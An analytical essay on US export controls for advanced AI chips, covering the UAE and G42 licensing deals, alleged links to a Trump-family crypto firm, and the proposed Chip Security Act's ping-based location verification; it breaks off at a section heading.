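In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that it needed licences to sell some of its A100 and H100 chips to certain customers, including some in the Middle East. AGBI, a Gulf business news site, noted that Nvidia gave no reason. A year earlier, officials had told Nvidia that a previous licence requirement addressed the risk of diversion to military users in China. BIS put the wider requirement into a public rule in October 2023. JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* says the added countries have a heightened risk of diversion to China, and gives the Emirates as its example.

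The October rule covered the Emirates because BIS already listed them in its country group for missile technology. That listing is poor evidence of whether a data centre will serve Chinese customers. But officials had better reasons to worry about the Emirates. Goods from all over the world pass through their ports, and G42, the country's leading AI company, had built its infrastructure with Huawei.

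### Microsoft, G42 and the Huawei equipment

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs G42. According to *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Democratic minority on the Senate Banking Committee, the US government had considered adding G42 to the Entity List because of its dealings with Huawei and other Chinese companies.

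In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a seat on the board. G42 said the partnership included a "first of its kind" Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement on security and AI safety. To get access to American technology, G42 had promised to give up its Chinese equipment and investments.

The promise about equipment passes the exchange test because removing Huawei hardware made the chips safer. Microsoft's board seat probably helped too, because Microsoft could lose its own licences.

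The promise about investments did less to protect the chips, although business ties with China might have made G42 more willing to help Chinese companies. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, was taking over G42's China fund. The Senate Democrats cite this as a sign that G42 was hiding its ties to Beijing. The takeover removed the fund from G42's books, but it would not reassure anyone worried about Abu Dhabi's overall links with China.

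The Senate Democrats also write that American intelligence officials reportedly caught G42 providing US technology that helped China improve its missiles. They cite a Financial Times article whose headline refers to "UAE technology", and providing that would be a less direct breach of American controls. If either version is right, the 2023 requirement had a sounder basis than the Emirates' place in a country group.

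### The agreements of May 2025

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, the same week his administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. In Riyadh he announced that Saudi Arabia would invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). The Saudi deals included large purchases of American chips.

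The agreement with the Emirates was more specific. Freifeld's Reuters report *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* described a draft that would let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027 and perhaps 2030. G42 would get 100,000 each year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would share the rest. For every facility G42 built in the UAE, it would have to build a similar one in the United States. Negotiators left the security requirements and the definition of an advanced chip to a later working group.

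A hundred thousand Blackwell chips, at 40,000 TPP each, have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s. In one year, G42 alone could have bought five times what the Diffusion Rule's country cap allowed all Emirati buyers with ordinary licences over three years. A Bloomberg report in Fortune (2025) put G42's total at the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s, which is four to six years of purchases at this rate. The change was smaller for American companies, because the Diffusion Rule would already have let approved ones put up to 7 percent of their computing power in the Emirates.

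On 15 May Trump and the Emirati president unveiled a site for the chips, a 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies. Five years of imports at the draft rate would total 2.5 million chips. Five gigawatts would supply 2 kilowatts per chip, about what a Blackwell chip uses with its share of servers and cooling, so the campus and the import figures seem to belong to the same plan.

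### Which terms reduce diversion

The published terms come from two documents. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) covers the campus, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) covers most of the financial terms.

| Term | Effect on the risk of diversion | Exchange test |
|---|---|---|
| Only large American cloud companies and approved providers may use the campus | Fewer users, whom American officials can identify | Passes |
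| Stricter checks on customers' identity | A Chinese company would find it harder to rent chips under another name | Passes |
| Emirati security rules closer to American ones, with protections against diversion | Depends on enforcement | Passes |
| Emirati money for American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates | None | Fails |
| $1.4 trillion of Emirati investment over ten years | None | Fails |

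The matching data centres are easier to defend if the goal is the American lead that Sullivan described in 2022. If every Emirati data centre brings an equal one in the United States, the Emirates cannot catch up through this deal. That is true only if the American data centres would not have been built anyway, which the published terms do not require the Emirates to show. But officials presented the investment as an economic gain, and the White House wrote that the AI agreement "supports" the $1.4 trillion commitment.

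Officials openly sought both security and money, but they did not explain why a control meant to keep chips from China should also bring in investment. The investment terms therefore meet the definition of mission creep. The rules on who may use the campus, however, serve the purpose of the 2023 requirement fairly directly.

The $1.4 trillion pledge may also have been a poor return for the chips. The Emirates made it in March, two months before the agreement. It comes to $140 billion a year from a country whose total direct investment in the United States was $35 billion in 2023, according to the White House. It also exceeds two years of the Emirates' economic output. Only the matching data centres clearly came from the chip negotiations, and their size depends on how much G42 builds at home.

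### The first licences

Six months later the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was to monitor (Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said the company had already put in place the required safeguards against diversion and unauthorised remote access (Il Denaro's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*, an Italian report of a Bloomberg interview).

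These licences were for much less than the May figures. At 40,000 TPP each, 35,000 chips come to 1.4 billion TPP, just below the 1.58 billion the Emirates could have reached under the Diffusion Rule by giving security assurances. So in its first round, the Trump administration approved about as much for G42 as the rule it had called overly burdensome would have allowed the whole country, but it also had an investment agreement.

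The same day, the Emirati ambassador in Washington welcomed the licences and listed Emirati investments in American data centres, energy and chip factories (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). His statement shows that his government wanted people to see the licences and the investments together, but it does not prove that officials would have refused the licences without the investments.

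### From licences to a standing permission

On 10 July 2026 BIS went much further. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country out of the missile group and into one made up mostly of close allies. That change alone would have ended the chip requirement that BIS had imposed through the missile group, so BIS wrote a separate one for the Emirates and then exempted a list of buyers:

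- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces;
- G42 and Core42, a company in the same group;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The Emirates are the only country in the new group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

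BIS cited Emirati help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, as well as the volume of trade and over $1 trillion of direct investment in the United States. It also called the Emirates a regional leader in export controls and noted that BIS keeps an enforcement officer there.

Only the reasons about Emirati export controls bear on diversion to China, since a government can be a loyal partner against Iran and still let its companies serve Chinese customers. The military reason is still a foreign policy purpose that BIS stated openly, so it resembles the open linkage of the Cold War more than the H200 tariff. The investment figure is harder to accept because it is almost 30 times the White House's figure for 2023 and probably includes shares and bonds held by Emirati state funds, which economists do not count as direct investment.

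The rule does less to explain why G42 itself had become trustworthy. The list of exempt buyers gives their names and what they may receive, but it attaches no security or reporting conditions to the AI chips. Such conditions would have to come from elsewhere, such as the agreement between the two governments. BIS's other restrictions on users and uses still apply.

BIS also changed who decides when another company in the Emirates asks to join the exempt list. The Commerce Secretary now decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Marco Rubio held both posts in May 2026. The rule gives the Defense and Energy departments no part in the decision. BIS also promised in advance to review favourably any applications for chips and servers involving MGX, an investment company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon. A former Commerce official told Freifeld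 that there would no longer be room for debate inside the administration over licences like G42's, which had been contentious because G42 might serve Chinese customers.

BIS kept some control over G42 and Core42 because their exemption expires on 6 April 2027. By then they must become American companies or apply for a new approval. An American G42 would be easier to investigate and punish. But if it only changed its place of incorporation, the same Emirati shareholders could still own it and the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi.

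### World Liberty Financial

Some critics believe private payments influenced these terms. World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company whose founders include Trump's three sons and two sons of Steve Witkoff, his envoy to the Middle East. Days before the inauguration in January 2025, investors tied to the Emirates bought 49 percent of the company for a reported $500 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026)). The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the deal, said Sheikh Tahnoon was involved. The Senate Democrats, relying on the same reporting, put the first payments at $187 million or more to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to the Witkoff family.

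Xiao then joined World Liberty's board, as did Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel. The Senate Democrats write that another G42 executive advised World Liberty while keeping his job at G42, and Fortune (2026) also reported his advisory role.

In May 2025, two weeks before the chip agreement, World Liberty announced a second transaction. The Decoder's *UAE poured billions into Trump-linked crypto firm as U.S. weighed chip deal*, summarising a New York Times investigation, describes it as a $2 billion investment in World Liberty. According to a more precise account by Senate Democrats, MGX was buying a stake in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and paid with World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. The issuer of a stablecoin holds the buyers' dollars and keeps the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion earns $80 million a year, and Bloomberg estimated that the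 Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of that.

The White House denied any connection between the investment and the chips. Its counsel said that Trump was not involved in business deals touching on his constitutional duties, and that Witkoff stayed out of official matters affecting his finances. A World Liberty spokesman defended the sale of the stake as good for the company, said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had a role in the sale, and called any claim of a link to chip policy "100% false".

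Witkoff's role is disputed. A person close to him told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he was briefed on the G42 negotiations but did not take part. The UnPopulist's *Trump's Spectacularly Corrupt Crypto-for-Chips Deal With the UAE Will Compromise National Security* quotes a New York Times report that he argued for giving the Emirates the chips while the family business was securing the investment.

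World Liberty does not dispute that it sold a stake, so the financial tie between the president's family and G42's chairman is well established. The evidence that this tie changed the chip terms is mostly timing. The Senate Democrats list ten policies that came after the investment and helped the Emirates, but one of them, ending the Diffusion Rule, also lifted the caps on Poland, India and well over a hundred other countries.

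Saudi Arabia offers only a rough comparison, because the Trump Organization has licensed its name to property projects there too. Humain received the same number of chips as G42 on the same day, so the November 2025 licences show no special favour to the Emirates. The July 2026 rule does favour them, but by then they had also helped in the war with Iran. None of this rules out influence, and the US government could have published its assessment of G42 to help dispel the suspicion.

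### Alignment, power and price

Defenders of the deals argue that the Emirates were choosing a supplier for decades to come and that it was better for them to choose the United States. "We are not hedging," Al Otaiba said in May 2026 (The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026)). The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the licences as part of a strategy of "compute diplomacy" and lists the precedent they set as one of their benefits to the United States. Lutnick emphasised that American companies would run the data centres and sell American-managed services across the region.

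American companies would also get Emirati capital to help pay for construction, and electricity, which takes years to secure for a large site in the United States. The Commerce Department added that the campus could serve nearly half the world's population from within 3,200 kilometres, but electricity is a stronger reason to build there, because distance matters little for a chatbot. A signal travels 3,200 kilometres and back through optical fibre in about 32 milliseconds, and even a round trip to the United States would add only a fraction of a second to an answer that takes several seconds.

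Critics reply that computing power is a strategic asset, and that a government should not help build it abroad and hope to keep control of it. Freifeld reported in 2025 that the Gulf could become a third centre of AI power alongside the United States and China. The campus is also within range of Iranian missiles. An American company may run a building in Abu Dhabi, but the Emirati government controls its electricity and who enters the country to inspect it.

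The critics also have a good case that Washington settled for too little. Huawei was short of chips even for China, so the Emirates had no comparable supplier in 2025. American negotiators could have asked for published security standards and regular inspections before announcing any number of chips, but they announced the campus first and left the requirements for later. The first licences were small and came with conditions, as defenders can point out, but the July rule then replaced those licences for G42 with a standing permission.

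The remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses part of the concern about China, because it caps service to Chinese companies at the equivalent of only 300 GB300 chips. Enforcing the cap depends on knowing who G42's customers are, which the identity checks promised in May 2025 were meant to establish.

### Deliveries by late 2026

Al Otaiba announced on 8 May 2026 that the first batch of chips had arrived. Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026) reports that the approval had depended on security assurances and on a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of safeguards under joint oversight. Al Otaiba said the first 200 megawatts of the campus would start operating "very soon". In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still listed that capacity as expected in 2026.

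At 2 kilowatts per chip, 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 chips, nearly three times G42's 2025 licence. The first phase therefore depends on further purchases, which G42 and the American companies have been able to make without a licence since July. According to G42 (2025), the 200 megawatts are part of Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that it is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank. In January Xiao expected to add 200 to 500 megawatts a quarter. Even at that pace, the rest of the 5-gigawatt campus would take two and a half to six years, and G42's exemption expires within the first year.

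## Location verification for exported chips

BIS tracks exported AI chips mainly through buyers' paperwork and occasional inspections, and smugglers have allegedly fooled both. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, the Justice Department charged employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, with sending $510 million worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. The smugglers allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove serial numbers. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024, which would be about a tenth of the country's capacity for training AI.

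The proposed Chip Security Act would make exporters use some form of location verification, meaning any method for confirming that an exported chip is at the location given in its licence. Eastland reported that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to put the act in the final version of the annual defence bill with minimal changes.

### Three versions of the act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for every exported AI chip, by any software, hardware or physical means. Two months later a House draft, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year and listed acceptable methods. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security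 Act*. The latest public text is the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, offered in June for the defence bill.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted methods | Any mechanism that verifies location | Inspections, attestations, ping-based signals or another method Commerce accepts | The same |
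| First requirement due | 180 days | One year | One year |
| How far it applies | Every exported AI chip | "To the maximum extent practicable" | As far as Commerce's own recommendations to Congress support it |
| Reporting of diversion or tampering | Within 180 days, Commerce must oblige licence holders to report promptly | The final rule must include it, within one year | The final rule may include it |
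| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years, then yearly for three years |
| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

Most of the changes give Commerce more time and discretion. If the June text became law in December 2026, Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and require the first mechanisms by December 2027. Improved mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines and argues that Commerce should act well before them.

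The accepted methods differ considerably in strength. Rehman reasonably objects that the act describes inspections only as "periodic". An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. The Super Micro case suggests that even an inspector who arrives on time may count dummy equipment as real.

An attestation is a signed statement that all the chips are accounted for. Under the June text, it must come from a company headquartered in the United States, a subsidiary of one, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce can punish an American company for a false statement more easily than it can punish a Malaysian one, but the provision also makes compliance easier for American cloud companies than for their foreign competitors, much like their exemption in the November 2026 rule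 on remote access.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need only ten more employees and $12 million through 2031 to write rules, review licences and find unlicensed exporters under the act. Most of the checking would therefore fall to companies.

### Measuring distance by delay

Ping-based verification uses the delay in a chip's reply to calculate the chip's maximum distance, since no signal can travel faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a trusted "landmark server" at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically in the reply, and a fresh random number in the message prevents anyone from replaying an old one.

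Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

Suppose a company has a licence for chips in Johor, Malaysia, and the landmark server is in Singapore. If a chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. That rules out China, since even the island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. The chip could still be in Jakarta, Indonesia, which is within 1,000 kilometres. If it also replied to a server in Jakarta within 4 milliseconds, it would be within 400 kilometres of that city, and so not in Johor.

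Delays make a chip seem farther away than it is. Cables rarely run straight, routers take time, and every millisecond the chip spends preparing its reply adds 100 kilometres to the apparent distance. An honest operator with a poor connection may therefore fail the check, but a chip in China cannot pass by answering slowly. However, radio links and lasers between satellites carry signals at up to 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious official would read 10 milliseconds as 1,500 kilometres, which still excludes Hainan.

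The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a chip's reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China, and ordinary network equipment can use up much of that time. Under the June text, Commerce could allow for this by requiring different mechanisms in different regions.

A smuggler would fail if they left a computer in Johor to receive the messages and forward them to a chip in Shenzhen, because the round trip between the two through fibre takes at least 25 milliseconds. The trick would work if the smuggler extracted the chip's secret key and put it in the Johor computer. How hard that is depends on the chip's design, which is one reason the June text calls for Commerce to estimate the cost of defeating each method at scale.

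### What a successful check leaves unknown

A successful check shows that a chip with a particular key was close enough to the server at that moment. It does not show where the chip is an hour later, so the checks have to be frequent. A chip's failure to respond does not show that it is in China. The chip might be broken, in storage or in a data centre that its owner keeps offline for security. Inspections would suit such sites better, and the Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* gives this as a reason for the act's flexibility.

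Location checks also don't identify who is using a chip. A Chinese company can train its model on computing power rented in Johor while every chip there passes the check. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) makes this point about Nvidia's own tracking tool. In the Megaspeed case, ping records could help establish whether chips had left Malaysia, but investigators would need customer records to find out who was renting them.

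Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that under the act, officials would know where a diverted processor was but could not disable it. They could punish the exporter and refuse the buyer's next licence. That would deter a cloud company that wants more chips every year, but not a shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment.

### Can the industry do it?

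The act's sponsors said from the start that the technology existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That November, Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor who once designed chips, said Nvidia had taken a different view in technical discussions. Its representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" but had never put it in writing, he said, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

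Foster's account is second-hand and he wants the act to pass, so Nvidia's products are better evidence. In December 2025 the company presented a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, and told Reuters that it could indicate which country a chip was in. Operators install the software on their servers, and the software sends readings such as usage, temperature and power consumption to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It can estimate location from the time messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. For Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, it can also confirm cryptographically that the components are genuine. It can't do this for the older generation that includes the H200, although Transformer reports that others have demonstrated delay-based verification on H100s.

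In early November 2026, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software a condition for new cloud partners in Southeast Asia, who get preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. On 30 November, three days before Jensen Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) based outside the United States. The software will let Nvidia verify chips' identity and location during BIS inspections, and Nvidia will also make its own visits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia named no penalties for refusing.

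Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a fifth of what the UAE could have imported in a year under the draft agreement. The company gave no date for the new requirement and did not explain how it would establish location during an inspection. Because the requirement is a private policy, Nvidia can also drop it whenever it chooses.

Given this evidence, it is hard to call location verification infeasible, at least for finding the country in which a cooperative customer keeps its chips. It is fairer to call it untested, because nobody has used the method on this scale against people trying to defeat it. Cost does not seem to be the obstacle, since Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September 2026 that ping-based checks were cheaper than the alternatives, according to Infobae.

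### The back-door dispute

In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities" (Vietnam Star). A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's normal security controls. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", which it said would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). That same week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said officials were discussing "software or physical changes" to chips for better location tracking (Taipei Times, 2025).

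A ping that the buyer knows about reads information from the chip without controlling it, so it is not a back door in this sense. Nvidia's warning about hackers applies much more strongly to a remote off switch, because an attacker who took control of one could shut down data centres, while an attacker who took control of a ping system could fake or learn locations.

Beijing's suspicion still has some basis in proposals by American lawmakers. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Foster wanted regulators both to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. Cotton's bill, introduced that month, would require a study of ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Neither proposal shows that Nvidia's chips contained a hidden switch, and Chinese officials, who were encouraging companies to buy domestic chips, also had a commercial reason to question Nvidia's. But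 a Chinese buyer could reasonably wonder whether software installed to report a chip's location might later do more.

The June text partly addresses this concern. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area) or physical hardware changes for location verification. But it would apply to chips exported lawfully to China, such as H200s, so Chinese buyers would also have to accept some form of American verification.

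### Which later uses would need new functions?

Location verification could drift from catching smugglers to other purposes if officials find new uses for the location data or add functions to the chips.

| Possible later use | What it would need | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a national cap like the Diffusion Rule's | Each chip's location and user | Commerce may keep this record |
| Measuring another country's computing power before trade talks | The same record | No limit on this use |
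| Verifying an international agreement on AI | The same record, and probably information about what chips are computing | The record only |
| Charging by hours of use (metering) | A usage count that the owner cannot alter | Not mentioned |
| Checking what a chip is computing | Workload verification | No longer on the list of methods to study |
| Disabling a chip remotely | A new control function | Neither ordered nor forbidden |

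The record of locations and users is easy to overlook because it requires only a database and no change to the chip. Commerce could require anyone involved in designing, selling or guarding exported chips to supply the information. The amendment applies ECRA's confidentiality rules to the record but does not limit its use to fighting smuggling. An American negotiator could consult it to see how badly a country needed its next shipment. Rehman would make the record mandatory, partly because it could help to verify a future treaty. People worried about AI safety might welcome that use, but it would be a new purpose and need its own justification.

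Metering would be a further step, though a smaller one than remote disabling. Fleet Intelligence already reports how heavily each chip is working, for the operator's benefit. A government that wanted a share of data centres' income could demand those figures without needing a new device. Nobody has proposed this, but it is not far-fetched, since officials found a way to collect 25 percent of the value of H200 sales. Operators could switch off the current software, so a reliable meter would need stronger protection against tampering.

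The May 2025 bill left the most room for new functions. It would have directed Commerce to consider mechanisms for "any national security or foreign policy objective" it thought appropriate, study workload verification, and require whatever further mechanisms it judged suitable. Mission creep would have been hard to identify because almost any new use would have fit this purpose. The June text removes that phrase and concentrates on smuggling, though it also lists preserving American "technology leadership" among the purposes of further mechanisms.

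The act's clause on kill switches prevents anyone from reading the act as requiring them, but it does not forbid Commerce to require them. Another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers under ECRA, so officials might try to make remote disabling a condition of a licence. Opponents would then have to argue that ECRA does not allow it. Foster plans to propose a separate law in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. If Congress openly debated and passed such a law, that would be a new justification rather than mission creep.

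The power to vary mechanisms by region "and by party" could give Commerce leverage without any new function. Commerce could accept a yearly inspection from one company and demand hourly pings from another. This would reflect a difference in risk if the first company had better security, but it would fail the exchange test if the company got easier terms in return for its government's promise to invest in American factories. Commerce may consider "foreign policy objectives" in these decisions. But to waive a requirement completely, it would have to find that several conditions were met and give Congress 30 days' notice with a quantitative analysis.

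### Would verification make broad bans unnecessary?

Supporters argue that location verification would reduce mission creep. According to the Center for AI Safety, BIS must currently choose between broad restrictions, which send buyers to Chinese suppliers, and freer exports, which let more chips reach smugglers. If officials could find diverted chips, they could approve more sales. By the same reasoning, honest buyers in Poland or Malaysia would need fewer special permissions, so Washington would have fewer to trade for investment or goodwill. Cotton's bill mentioned "increased flexibility in export controls" as a possible benefit, and the June text asks Commerce for any recommendations on loosening the rules for countries where chips carry the mechanisms.

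This argument is strongest for the Diffusion Rule's caps and the licence requirements on Southeast Asian countries, to the extent that they rest on the fear that chips will physically move to China. It does not help with the 2022 ban on sales to Chinese companies, because checking a chip's location does not distinguish civilian from military users, who may share an address. Location verification also would not make the limits on remote access unnecessary.

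Not all the sponsors expected looser controls, either. At the committee vote, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman, spoke of "winning the AI Arms Race", and John Moolenaar said the bill would protect American jobs and industry (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to lead BIS to refuse more licences.

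Better information could also make bargaining easier. The Diffusion Rule's caps would have been difficult to enforce because officials had no reliable count of the chips in each country. With a current record, they could set a limit for each buyer, check compliance monthly and raise the limit in return for a concession. Verification could lead to fewer conditions or more precise ones, depending on how Commerce uses the information. The June text calls for Commerce only to recommend changes, not to lift any restrictions.

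## Why the law let the purpose change

The Chip Security Act would leave many choices to the Commerce Department, as American export control law already does. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), Congress listed many purposes for which the president may control exports and gave almost no one else a way to challenge how he uses them.

### The purposes in ECRA

Congress listed the purposes of export controls in a statement of policy in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title. The first two are to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's "military potential" and harm American security, and to restrict exports where necessary "to further significantly the foreign policy of the United States". Officials could defend most of the later uses of the chip controls by citing some part of the longer list that follows.

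| Wording in ECRA | What officials could defend with it |
|---|---|
| "military programs that could pose a threat" | The 2022 controls on sales to China |
| "qualitative military superiority" | Keeping the largest possible lead in chips |
| "defense industrial base" | Protecting American orders from foreign demand |
| "the foreign policy of the United States" | The truces with China; the exemption for the Emirates |
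| "competitive in global markets" | H200 sales to keep Nvidia's market share |

None of this wording covers raising revenue, and ECRA bans licence fees.

The broadest purpose in the law is foreign policy. Congress mentioned human rights and democracy as examples but did not limit the term to them. The president largely decides what American foreign policy is, so he can bring a new use of the controls within this purpose by adopting a new policy. A trade truce counts as foreign policy, and so does rewarding the Emirates for help against Iran.

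CSIS reads the statute more narrowly, and some of the text supports it. Officials may use controls "only to the extent necessary", and controls that the United States imposes alone "should be limited" to protecting specific interests. Congress also wrote that officials may use the power "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the statement. Read literally, this would require every control to serve every objective, from stopping weapons proliferation to cooperating with allies. Few controls could do that, even sound ones. A more sensible reading is that officials must weigh all the objectives and may not pursue one at the expense of the rest, but even that would need a court to enforce it.

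The previous statute allowed bargaining more explicitly. The U.S. Congress' *Export Administration Act of 1979* (1979) made it American policy to use export controls, "including license fees", to make other countries lift restrictions on supplies. This applied only if the restrictions threatened serious inflation or shortages in the United States or were meant to influence U.S. foreign policy, and the president had to try cooperation first. China's rare-earth licensing in 2025 closely fits these conditions. Under the old clause, the president could have restricted ethane exports and said openly that he wanted magnets in return.

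Congress left that clause out of ECRA. Critics can argue that this withdrew permission to bargain over supplies, while defenders can answer that "foreign policy" is broad enough to include it. The critics are clearly right about fees, which Congress later banned. The omission is weaker evidence on bargaining, because a broad permission can make a narrower one unnecessary. One advantage of the old clause was that officials had no need to disguise what they were doing. In 2025, by contrast, BIS reportedly cited a military risk to justify the ethane control.

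### Few chances to object

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones. Courts can strike down a rule that the agency has not adequately justified. The U.S. Code exempts most work under ECRA from both the comment process and this court review. BIS can therefore use a control for a new purpose without giving reasons that anyone outside the government can test. It sometimes asks for comments anyway, but usually after the rule has taken effect.

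There are good reasons for the exemption when BIS tightens a control. Chinese companies would use two months' notice of a new chip restriction to stockpile, and judges are poorly placed to assess intelligence about weapons programmes. But the exemption also covers decisions to loosen controls, which carry no danger of stockpiling. BIS could have asked for comments before it eased the rules for the H200 in January 2026, or before it extended the suspension of the affiliates rule. Congress could have limited the exemption to new restrictions.

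Before any change to the regulations, the president must notify one committee in each house and explain the change's "intent and rationale". The committees can object, but they can't stop the change. An "is informed" letter to a single company changes no regulation, so this requirement appears not to apply to it. The public learned about the letters on the H20 and ethane because Nvidia and Enterprise Products told their investors. A company without public shareholders might not have disclosed such a letter.

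Commerce must also keep licence applications, licences and the reasons for its decisions confidential unless the secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. Exporters can fairly claim some secrecy, since competitors would like to know their customers and prices. But the confidentiality rule would also hide the best evidence for the exchange test, a file showing that officials refused a sale, obtained an unrelated concession and then approved the sale.

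In Congress, the chairman or senior minority member of a relevant committee can demand licensing records, but the committee may publish confidential material only if its full membership decides that secrecy would harm the national interest. Since August 2025, Commerce has also had to send Congress a report naming applicants, buyers and decisions (the U.S. Code's *Licensing*). The report covers buyers in arms-embargoed countries only if they appear on one of two BIS lists.

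The value of these powers became clear in November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), they showed that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which is separate from the two BIS lists. If Tencent's chips were all H200s, they would have had three times the computing power that the Diffusion Rule's basic cap allowed a whole middle-tier country. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, but the public learned of the approvals six months later, and only because Mast chose to release the records.

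Allies no longer have the veto they had in CoCom either. ECRA requires the president only to "seek to secure the cooperation" of other governments. The United States also has a practical reason to act alone, because the multilateral groups that replaced CoCom have become less useful. Russia belongs to some of them and, according to Just Security, has begun to block proposals that members would once have accepted. An allied veto would have forced Washington to explain to governments with their own views of the risk why it was allowing chip sales. It would not necessarily have kept the controls to their original purpose, since CoCom's members went along with most of the "China tilt".

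### Companies, departments and the president

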